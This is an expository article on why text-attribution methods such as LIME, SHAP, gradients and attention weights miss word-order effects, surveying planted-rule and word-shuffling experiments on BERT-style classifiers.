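The Python package for LIME has an option called "bow" (bag of words), which is on by default. The documentation advises turning it off only if the classifier uses word order or if the explanation scores single characters. A user with an order-sensitive classifier might therefore expect turning it off to reveal the effect of order.

With LIME's bag-of-words option on, LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together and gives them one score. With it off, LIME scores each occurrence separately and replaces a missing word with the dummy word "UNKWORDZ" instead of closing the gap. The two instances of "the" in "germany is the powerhouse of the eu" can then have different scores, which is useful if, for instance, a classifier uses only the start of a document. But neither setting reorders the words. With the option off, "Dogs chase cats" without its verb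 becomes "dogs UNKWORDZ cats", and if classifiers A and B skip the dummy word, their explanations are still identical.

A more flexible surrogate has the same limitation. ELI5, another Python library, uses single words and pairs of neighboring words in its default formula. According to its documentation, this formula may not be able to imitate a classifier that reacts to a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end. ELI5 can also make the formula depend on position, which solves that problem but adds noise and requires more samples. However, the sample texts still come from removing words, according to the library's tutorial, *black box text classifiers*. A surrogate trained on shortened versions of "dogs chase cats" might give a high score to the pair "dogs chase", which looks like evidence that order matters. A surrogate for B would give the pair the same score, because it would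 learn from the same texts and outputs.

### Zeros, equal shares and flat word lists

Leave-one-out can give every word a score of zero even when the classifier gives a label a probability close to 1. This happens whenever the evidence is redundant, as it usually is in reversed sentences. Deleting a word from the sentence about Germany hardly changed the probability in the earlier calculation, so a heat map of these scores would be almost blank.

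Using log odds instead of probabilities makes the scores visible but not more informative. Deleting any word removes one pair with odds of 4 to 1 and lowers the output by ln 4, or about 1.39, so every word gets the same score.

Single deletions often have little effect in ordinary tasks too. Pham and colleagues found that removing one word reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers only slightly. They also tested a variant that keeps the text natural by replacing each word with likely alternatives predicted by BERT. This variant gives near-zero scores to predictable words, regardless of their importance to the classifier. For "stepping" in "stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" itself with a probability of 98%, so the replacement hardly changes the text.

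Shapley values can't all be zero here, because they must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this requirement completeness. In the sentence about Germany, the six neighboring pairs give the full text log odds of 6 × ln 4, or 8.32, and an empty text has log odds of zero. If the strength of the evidence depends only on the number of pairs left, all seven words are interchangeable and each gets 8.32/7, or 1.19. "Germany" and "of" receive equal credit, although neither carries any information about the label, because the method assigns scores only to words and so has to divide the effect of order among them.

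People often average such scores over many texts to find the words that a model associates with each class. For an order-only label, the result is flat, at least for the ideal classifier described earlier, which compares how likely a text is forward and backward. Its log odds are

L(x) = ln P(x) − ln P(r(x))

where r(x) is the reversal of x. Swapping x and r(x) changes only the sign, so L(r(x)) = −L(x). Deleting a word and then reversing the text gives the same result as reversing it and then deleting the word. Each shortened version of the reversed sentence therefore has exactly the opposite output to its counterpart from the original. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values follow the outputs, so each word's score in the reversed sentence is exactly the opposite of its score in the original. LIME's scores do the same apart from sampling noise, because, as Mardaoui and Garreau prove, they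 are linear in the model's output.

Every word's score then averages zero over complete pairs. Making a separate list for each class doesn't help. If "the" counts 0.4 toward "original" in one text of a pair, it counts 0.4 toward "reversed" in the other, so the two classes have identical lists. A trained classifier will deviate somewhat from this symmetry, so its lists will differ a little. These differences reflect quirks of the model, since both classes have the same vocabulary.

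### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods, relevance propagation and attention methods score words without deleting any. They use quantities inside the network, so they can give words different scores in two models that have the same outputs for every shortened text. The proof for deletion methods therefore doesn't apply to them. But they also usually return one number per word, and in many transformers that number combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position.

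Some transformers, such as the small one analyzed in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), add the position embedding to the word embedding. A gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to this sum. Equal changes to the two embeddings have the same effect on the sum, so the derivative is the same for both. A large gradient at "dogs" could therefore mean that the output depends strongly on which word is there, or on where the word is.

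The method then reduces the list of derivatives to one number. Some versions use the average or the norm of the list. Another, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the corresponding entry of the vector and adds up the products. The total includes contributions from the word and its position, but the reader sees only the total.

Integrated gradients follow the output along a path from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

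scoreⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The usual path is a straight line. As α rises from 0 to 1, each word goes from its reference value to its full value without changing position. If the reference is a blank text, the path contains weakened versions of the sentence, all with the words in their original order.

A small example shows that this method can also fail to separate an order-sensitive model from one that ignores order. Represent "dogs" by 1, "cats" by −1 and a blank by 0, and consider two models of a two-word text:

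f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)/2

g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂²)/2

Both models output 1 for "dogs cats". For "cats dogs", f outputs −1 and g still outputs 1. With a blank text as the reference, integrated gradients gives "dogs" and "cats" a score of 1/2 each in "dogs cats", for both models. Gradient times input does distinguish the models on this text, with scores of 1/2 for f and 1 for g, but these scores don't show that the difference has to do with word order.

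Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result, which covers every method that is complete and also treats separate effects separately, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Among sufficiently flexible models, such as ordinary neural networks, many pairs share the same scores for an input but respond quite differently when one of its features changes. Someone who has only the scores generally can't predict that response better than by random guessing, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the model is insensitive to the feature. The theorem shows that the difficulty isn't confined to text, but it doesn't replace the argument about deletions, because it assumes continuous inputs and concerns changes to a feature's value rather than to the order of features.

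Relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each layer roughly in proportion to what they contributed, but the exact split depends on the rule. Sarpong and Commey note that for one common rule and a simple type of network, the result is identical to gradient times input. For the model f above, relevance propagation would also assign 1/2 to each word. In a transformer that adds position embeddings to word embeddings, the relevance that reaches a word's vector belongs to the sum of the two, so a single score again covers both word and position.

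### Attention weights

Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain, because the network computes them anyway. In Lopardo and colleagues' model, the weight of the word at place t is

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(q · kᵤ / √d)

Here q is a vector that represents the features that get high weight, kₜ is a vector computed from the word and position embeddings at place t, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights add up to 1 and are all positive, so they can't show whether a word counts toward "original" or "reversed".

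Attention weights also mix word and position. Since kₜ comes from a sum, the exponential is a factor for the word times a factor for the position. Suppose the factor for "dogs" is 3 in one model, the factor for first position is 3 in another, and all other factors are 1. For "dogs chase cats", both models have attention weights of 60%, 20% and 20%. When the sentence is reversed, the 60% stays with "dogs" in the first model and moves to "cats" in the second. If the information averaged with these weights depends only on the words, the reversal leaves the first model's output unchanged but can change the second's. The weights for the original sentence can't be used to tell which model produced them.

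Lopardo and colleagues summarize a long-running dispute over whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it doesn't, because attention weights correlated poorly with other importance scores and very different weights could leave a prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights without retraining the rest of the model, and that attention might still be one explanation among several. Lopardo and colleagues agree with Jain and Wallace. In their analysis, gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights alone. On one review, the attention scores ranked "popular" highest. All the methods compared marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label.

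### Why transformers do not fit a sum of word scores

Additive scores also describe transformers poorly for a reason other than word order. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer without position embeddings can't compute a sum of word scores, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. If an additive model gives "perfect" 1.5 points, it gives "perfect perfect" 3 points, and so on. A transformer averages information from the words with attention weights that add up to 1, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. Its output is therefore the same for every length, and adding more layers doesn't change this.

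Position embeddings could in principle let a network count the words, but Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size cannot realistically learn to do this for every possible text. To test this, they trained standard models with position embeddings (BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2) on texts made from ten words whose scores added up. When "perfect" was repeated, the outputs of these models stayed almost constant, while simpler fully connected networks followed the sum of the word scores fairly well. As a result, SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

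Their remedy is a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each word two scores. The value v is the word's effect on its own, and the importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from a text and predicted how the output would change, SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than the best competing method's.

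This improvement is real but unrelated to word order. The formula doesn't use word positions, so it gives "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same result. The test of its accuracy also relied on deleting words, so an explanation can do very well on it and still miss word order completely.

### Is any of these scores wrong?

There is a good case that none of these scores is wrong. The leave-one-out scores of zero are correct because classifier A can recognize the direction of "dogs chase cats" from any two of its words. The Shapley value of 1/3 is also correct because it is the average effect of adding a word when all the words keep their places. Even the credit for words that carry no information about the label is defensible. The scores describe what affects a model's output, not what distinguishes the classes in the data, and classifier A can't detect order without at least two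 words.

Sarpong and Commey generalize this defense. They argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually the wrong question, because each rests on different assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter. They conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which researchers should report along with the scores. The same caution applies to the best-known argument for SHAP, the proof in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that only one additive explanation has a set of desirable properties. The proof is a reason to prefer SHAP to other additive explanations, but it doesn't establish that an additive explanation can represent what the model does.

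The defense is convincing about the calculations, but a heat map doesn't show how its colors are defined. A reader who sees "dogs" highlighted in a text labeled "original" will naturally conclude that the classifier assigned the label because the text contains that word. This is false for classifier A, because "Cats chase dogs" contains the same word and A labels it "reversed".

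## What have experiments with planted order rules found?

The rules of classifiers A and B could each be stated in one sentence. Nobody can read a trained network's rule this way, so when its heat map looks wrong, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. To help tell which, researchers plant a rule. They add a clue to the training texts, make the label depend on it, check that the model has learned it, and then see whether the explanations highlight it. In a few of these experiments, the rule involves word order.

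### Finding two planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues tested the order-only marker rule described earlier alongside two simpler rules. In the single-token rule, the presence of one invented token decides the label. In the token-in-context rule, that token counts only if another invented token occurs anywhere in the same text. In the ordered-pair rule, which is the one described earlier, the label depends on which of two markers comes first. The texts came from SST2 (film-review excerpts averaging 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or not. The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger.

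They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words one after another. They then ranked the tokens of each test text by their attribution scores. Their main measure, precision, is the share of the planted tokens that reach the top of the ranking, which for an ordered pair means the top two places. These are the results for the ordered pair:

| Method | BERT, SST2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, comments | LSTM, SST2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, comments |
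|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Every method beat a random ranking, which scored 0.10 or less, but none was near perfect for both networks. The norm of the gradient found nearly every pair in BERT but only about half of the markers in the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT.

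When the LSTM's tokens on IMDB are ranked by gradient norm, a reader would have to go down to the 50th token, on average, to find both markers. A reader who looked only at the top tokens would often see one marker and assume that it decides the label by itself, which the planted rule excludes.

Details of the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, gradients had a precision of almost 1 when each token's gradient was summarized by its norm, but just above 0.4 when it was averaged, because averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel. On IMDB with BERT, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000, and hardly rose after that. LIME also did better on average when it replaced missing tokens with a placeholder than when it erased them.

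A method that found one planted word did not always find two. Gradient times input always found the single planted token when applied to the LSTM, but its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule.

The film reviews kept their original wording, which agreed with the planted label about half the time, so ordinary words might have contributed to the predictions. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test on texts whose original label contradicted the planted one and got very similar results. But each figure comes from a single trained model, and explanations can change considerably between training runs.

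### Finding the tokens is not finding their order

Precision compares two sets of tokens without regard to their order. Suppose a text is negative if the marker "zig" comes before the marker "zag", and positive if "zag" comes first. In both cases, the explanation with the best precision ranks both markers at the top. The gradient norm, the best method for BERT, has no negative values, so it can't show which label a marker favors. Even with perfect precision, it can highlight the same two tokens in the same colors for two texts with opposite predictions.

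An ideal explanation of the token-in-context rule also highlights two tokens. With BERT, the gradient norm scored 0.87 to 0.99 on that rule, nearly as high as on the ordered pair. A reader who sees two highlighted tokens can't tell which rule produced them, even though order decides the label in the ordered pair and is irrelevant to the other rule.

Signed scores provide a little more information. Deleting either marker from a text where "zig" comes first removes the planted evidence for "negative", so both markers count toward that label. Where "zag" comes first, both count toward "positive". A reader who compared many such texts would see that each marker counts toward different labels in different texts, which rules out a fixed effect for each word. The reason could still be either the order of the markers or something in the surrounding text. Telling these apart would require swapping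 the markers and running the model again.

*OrdShap* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where changing the order of a patient's tests and medications altered a model's prediction about the length of the hospital stay, though the items themselves were the same. Word positions are also the subject of Lütke-Stockdiek, Grimme and colleagues (2025), *Out of Order: On the Importance of Word Positions in Explaining Text Classification*, whose keywords include evolutionary algorithms and counterfactuals, meaning changed inputs that lead to a different prediction. (It is a different work from the *Out of Order* by Pham and colleagues.)

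### The same word in two places

A planted clue is a reliable test of an explanation only if the model has to use the clue. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues placed images of dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and argued that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) found that a model trained on those pictures could also do well from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might have been right.

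Their solution is to make the original evidence unreliable before planting new evidence. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. No model can then be expected to exceed an accuracy of max(r, 1 − r) from the original content, and at r = 0.5 that content is useless for predicting the label. They then alter each input to match its new label. A model that clearly beats the limit must be using the alteration. On 1,000 test texts, a guessing classifier has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting even 55% right, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

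They applied this to 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention learned the rule and exceeded 97% accuracy. Articles, the only words that carried information about the label, made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention.

A harder version made the position of the articles matter. In one dataset, the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label, and those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. In another dataset, the halves switched roles. Zhou and colleagues wanted to see whether attention would go to similar but irrelevant words, but the design also comes close to an order-only label. Word counts reveal the label when both halves have the same article, but in about half of the reviews the articles differ, and the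 label then depends on which half has which article. A bag-of-words classifier would get roughly 75% right (all of the matching reviews and half of the others). The trained models again exceeded 97%, so they must have used position.

| Informative articles | Attention on informative articles | Their share of words | Attention on irrelevant articles | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
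| Second half | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

These are averages over 11 training runs. When the second half was informative, articles received about three times their share of attention, but irrelevant articles received as much as informative ones. When the first half was informative, the average looks better, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In the first run, attention went only to the informative articles, but this pattern did not persist in later runs.

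The LSTM combines information from the whole review, in both directions, before the attention weights apply, so a weight on the word next to an article can pass on information about the article. This may explain how the models succeeded with so little attention on the informative words, but it also means that a reader can't treat each weight as a score for its own word.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the simple version of the task, these models selected the articles almost perfectly. When only half of the articles were informative, they still selected almost only articles, but some came from the uninformative half. This problem was worse for models trained by reinforcement learning than for those trained by a smoother approximation. Unselected words could not affect the classification, but some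 of the selected words had no effect either.

### Networks with a rule built in

An accuracy of 100% shows that a model follows the planted rule on the test texts, but not how it computes the answer. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this uncertainty by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand. One task was to decide whether a string of letters contains any of the subsequences ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. The order of a and b matters, since ab counts and ba doesn't, but c and d count in either order.

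Hao built two networks for this task. One counts the letters and the pairs found so far. The other simulates a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as each letter arrives. Both networks solve the task perfectly, but all five attribution methods Hao tried produced misleading heat maps. The methods were occlusion (replacing a letter's vector with zeros), the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation.

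The string aacb contains the subsequence ab twice, once with each a, and the c plays no part. Hao expected scores for both a's and the b, but some heat maps highlighted the c and others missed at least one a. Occlusion gives both a's a score of zero because removing either one leaves the other to form ab with the b, so the answer stays the same. Only removing the b changes the answer, so a reader would see one important letter where the rule requires two in a particular order.

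As with reversed sentences, the zeros come from redundancy and are correct in a limited sense. The differences between the two networks are harder to justify. In theory, the three gradient-based methods should give the same scores to networks that compute the same function, however they are built. Hao found that they could give visibly different heat maps for nearly identical models with the same order rule. For "Dogs chase cats", two classifiers that use order differently received identical scores.

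### Highlights when there is nothing to find

An explanation can also highlight a word or position that doesn't predict the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with data that contained no rule. They generated 20-token sequences with random labels, 8,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and periods, and another mixed periods and commas. In a third, every sequence contained the same punctuation marks, each once, in random order. The sequences in this third dataset therefore differ only in order, which doesn't predict the random labels.

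Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, with ten random seeds each. The models performed at chance level, as expected. The researchers then recorded which token in each test sequence scored highest under each of six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and each of the last two multiplied by the input. Without any bias, these tokens would be spread evenly over the 20 positions and over the types of token.

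They measured departures from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that always chose the first position would score about 0.9, while random choices over ten runs would score no more than about 0.02. The plain gradient showed the strongest preferences overall:

| Data | BERT, position | BERT, token | ModernBERT, position | ModernBERT, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Table", "the" and periods | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
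| Periods and commas | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Each punctuation mark once | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

(The token columns are not strictly comparable between datasets, because the highest possible value is lower when there are fewer types of token.)

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favored the start of sequences of periods and commas, with no real preference between the two marks. When each mark occurred once, the gradient favored certain marks and hardly any position. Integrated gradients spread more evenly over positions than the plain gradient in the sequences of periods and commas, but favored periods. When each mark occurred once, LIME's position preference was 0.03 for ModernBERT, close to chance, and 0.24 for BERT. The newer ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more bias toward particular tokens in 15 of 18.

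Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences to the methods, reasoning that a bias in the model would appear in every method's explanations. This is good evidence that the methods contribute to the preferences, but it doesn't rule out that the models do too. A network trained on random labels can still acquire a real sensitivity to its first token, and methods that define importance differently may score that sensitivity differently.

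Some token always has the highest score, even if all the scores are close to zero. Two standard tests compare the model's output on the full sequence with its output on the top token alone, and with its output on everything except that token. In the dataset where each mark appears once, the average differences were between 0 and 0.07 in probability. A heat map scaled to its own highest value would hide how small these effects were.

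When only word order decides the label, an explanation method that favors certain positions can mislead. It can highlight the first word in text after text even when neither the words nor their positions have anything to do with the label. Someone who suspects that the classifier uses word order might take this pattern as confirmation.

### A class without a marker word

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied how much explanations depend on randomness in training. For each dataset, they trained 200 models that differed only in the random seed, using RoBERTa for English texts and CamemBERT, a similar transformer, for French ones. The seed affects the order of the training texts, which neurons training temporarily switches off, and the starting weights of the final layer. They then used relevance propagation to generate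 explanations from 100 equally accurate models and compared them.

Loncour and colleagues' first dataset had 10,000 ten-word sentences, with "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They also made a copy with the words of each sentence shuffled. Word order didn't decide the label in either version, and every model reached 100% accuracy on the version it was trained on. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the other models. The correlation was almost perfect for normal sentences, where the name got a high score and other words got very low ones. It was slightly lower for shuffled sentences, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the 80 texts. They suspect that models trained on shuffled text pick up small, useless relations between words, which then appear in the explanations.

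In another dataset, they replaced "James" with random words, so that a sentence belonged to one class if it contained "John" and to the other if it didn't. Explanations for the class without "John" had a stability of only about 0.7. A missing word identifies this class, but relevance propagation can only score words that are present. On average, the highest scores seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

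The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations contained more noise. A single strong marker makes explanations look stable because its score differs from the others by much more than the noise. Suppose random variation between models shifts every word's score by about 0.1. If one word has an average score of 1 and the other nine have 0, a model's scores will correlate with the average scores at about 0.95. If the average scores differ from one another by only about 0.1, the same noise lowers the correlation to about 0.71.

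With an order-only label, neither class has a marker word, so it is reasonable to expect unstable scores for both. Loncour and colleagues didn't test this case. Even stable scores wouldn't show that an explanation is correct, since the explanations for 100 models might all highlight the first word because of the same position bias.

Zhou and colleagues found a related problem with images. When the label depended on whether a picture had a watermark, attribution methods often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence. LIME can hide an existing watermark but can't easily add a missing one, just as it can delete words but can't reverse their order.

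### From planted rules to natural text

Planted pairs somewhat resemble patterns in real data. Bastings and colleagues cite work showing that BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither the number 3 alone nor the same words scattered through the review would make it negative. A method that fails to find two planted tokens in a film review can hardly be relied on to find such a rating. Finding the planted tokens is weaker evidence that a method would find real ratings, because the tokens are new vocabulary items with no other use, while "out" and "of" are common words.

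Reversed sentences are harder still, because the evidence for their direction is spread over many pairs of words. If every word is part of the evidence, the correct set is the whole sentence, and any ranking of the words, even a random one, gets a perfect precision score. The ordered pair makes measurement possible by confining order to two known places, but it leaves out the way natural word order spreads evidence across a sentence.

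Unlike datasets with planted rules, natural datasets have no known correct explanation. Loncour and colleagues compared explanations for two real tasks, sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and news reports from opinion pieces. The stability of the explanations differed significantly between the tasks. They suggest that the two sciences have distinctive vocabularies, while recognizing opinion requires more attention to relations between words. That would fit the results for sentences with and without "John". But the press articles were more than twice as long as the abstracts, and the models were less accurate on them, at about 96% compared with 99.8%. Loncour and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as length and language could explain part of the difference.

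## How often does word order decide what a model predicts?

Reversed sentences and planted markers are artificial tests. If real classifiers react mostly to which words a text contains, word scores may describe them well enough. Around 2020, several research groups found evidence for this view when they shuffled the words of ordinary texts and most predictions stayed the same.

### Shuffling ordinary texts

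In *Out of Order*, Pham and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six two-label tasks from GLUE, which was then a standard test of English language understanding. For each model, they kept only held-out examples that it labeled correctly, with equal numbers of each label, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would score 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example, left any second text unchanged, and tested the models again. In another version, they only swapped two random nouns. The table shows the resulting accuracy, averaged over the three models.

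| Task | Question | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Is this film-review excerpt positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| QNLI | Does this passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

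Outside the grammar task, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions survived shuffling. These figures look more impressive than they are, because a model that merely guessed after shuffling would still be right half the time. Pham and colleagues allow for this with a sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / 50

Here, p is the percent accuracy after shuffling. A score of 0 means shuffling did not change accuracy, and 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The grammar task scores 0.99, RTE 0.49 and QNLI 0.21. On RTE, shuffling one sentence therefore removed about half of the models' advantage over guessing.

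The noun swaps are better evidence for the objection. One swap turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the duplicate-question task, such swaps changed 13.1% of predictions. Even if every change affected a true duplicate, the models would still have labeled about 74% of true duplicates as duplicates after the swap.

Pham and colleagues also compared LIME's word scores before and after shuffling. On four of the six tasks, the average size of the scores changed by about 0.008, compared with 0.036 on the grammar task. But they used only texts that RoBERTa labeled correctly in all five shuffled versions, and stable scores are unsurprising when word order doesn't affect the label.

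Word scores can be a good explanation when shuffling a text's words doesn't change the prediction. In film reviews whose prediction stayed the same in every shuffle, the label was always positive when LIME's top word was on a list of positive words, and negative 94.4% of the time when it was on a list of negative words. For example, a reader can learn most of what matters from a highlight on "thrilling" in "the film's performances are thrilling".

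Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each example, in which no word of either sentence kept its place. For 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version.

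That often-quoted number is weak evidence, because a program that picked one of the three labels at random for each version would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more useful figure is the share of shuffled versions that RoBERTa labeled correctly, which was 70.7% for examples it originally got right. Guessing would give about 33%, and a model that ignored order would give 100%. RoBERTa was closer to ignoring order than to guessing, but it changed its answer for nearly three in ten shuffled versions. On ANLI, a harder collection written to fool earlier models, the figure was only 39% to 48%.

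### Learning a task without word order

A model trained only on normal sentences may behave unpredictably on scrambled ones. *How effective is BERT without word ordering?* (Hessel and Schofield, 2021) avoided this problem by shuffling the training texts as well. It also removed capitals and punctuation. The results show how well BERT can learn each task from a bag of words. The last column gives results for a simple classifier that averages word embeddings.

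| Task | BERT, normal text | BERT, shuffled text | Averaged embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 79.8 | 56.0 |
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 72.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| CoLA | 50.7 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

(The figures are accuracies in percent, except for CoLA, where they are correlations multiplied by 100, so that 0 is chance.)

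Most of the losses look small, but the models made few errors to begin with. Without word order, BERT's error rate on film reviews rose from 7.4% to 13.3%, an increase of about 80%.

Neither classifier in the last two columns had access to word order, yet BERT did 23.8 points better on MNLI. Some of that advantage comes from BERT's earlier training on large amounts of text, but BERT can also use combinations of words, which an average cannot do. As with "not good" and "not bad", separate word scores can therefore mislead even where order hardly matters.

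In the question-and-passage task, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) matched similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". Switching off these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. The evidence is the match between two words, as with "Rodney" in the earlier fact-checking example.

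### A model can ignore order that would help it

A model's indifference to shuffling doesn't show that the task makes no use of order. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measured instead how much word order helps in learning the labels. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the texts of a dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob in batches. After each batch, both train the same model on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next batch. A label to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits:

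- a label predicted with probability 90% costs 0.15 bits;
- a label predicted with probability one third costs 1.58 bits.

The total message is short if the labels are easy to learn from the texts. Perez and colleagues estimated its length for up to 10,000 examples per task, once with normal texts and once with shuffled ones.

Word order shortened the message needed to encode the labels on every GLUE task tested. On MNLI, the message was 75% as long with shuffled texts as it was without any texts, and 50% as long with normal texts. If the three labels are equally common, encoding 10,000 of them takes about 15,800 bits without texts, 11,900 with shuffled texts and 7,900 with normal ones. On the grammar task, shuffled texts didn't shorten the message at all.

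This seems to conflict with Hessel and Schofield's loss of only 4.4 points on MNLI, but they measured accuracy after training on the full dataset of nearly 400,000 examples. The length of the message depends on the whole course of learning, including the early stages when the model has seen few labels. Word order may help a model learn faster even if a large dataset later lets it do nearly as well without word order.

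Perez and colleagues had to estimate message length with particular models, so their description of it as an intrinsic property of the dataset is a little too strong. Most of these models had already been trained on large amounts of normally ordered text, so they may have handled normal sentences better partly because of that training.

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy on a task but differ greatly in how much they depend on word order. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words before training it on the usual tasks. On RTE, its sensitivity score was 0.72 with this extra training and 0.38 without it, while its average accuracy on normal texts was 73.2% and 72.2%, respectively.

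Chen and colleagues attribute much of this insensitivity to redundancy. "Is chasing two balls the cat" is still easy to understand, because balls don't chase anything and "is" needs a singular subject. They used the sentence-restoring model described earlier to estimate how recoverable each sentence was, then checked whether RoBERTa predicted the same label after the words were scrambled. More recoverable sentences kept their labels more often, although the uncertainty interval for the overall effect just included zero. Recoverability mattered a lot for yes-or-no questions about a passage and for choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, but hardly at all for film reviews.

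Some sentences can be restored in more than one sensible way. One question in their data asked how India would be affected if Donald Trump became president of the US. Their model rearranged it into a question about how the US would be affected if the president of India became Donald Trump.

### When the same words mean something else

Random shuffling usually produces nonsense, so it tests whether disorder changes a model's predictions. Real errors are more likely when a different order also makes sense. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built from such cases. In one example, the model must decide whether "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". It doesn't, but BERT trained on MNLI got 0% of these subject–object swaps right.

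Little in the training data would have taught the model to do better. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI examples in which every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these examples and failed to follow in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

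On these swaps, BERT's answer is wrong, but an explanation that ignores word order may still describe BERT fairly well, because BERT hardly used word order. McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. After this training, BERT did very well on HANS, so it must have used word order, an essential factor that a list of word scores would leave out. Its accuracy on MNLI was 84.1% before and 84.4% after, so the change did not show up in the usual test score.

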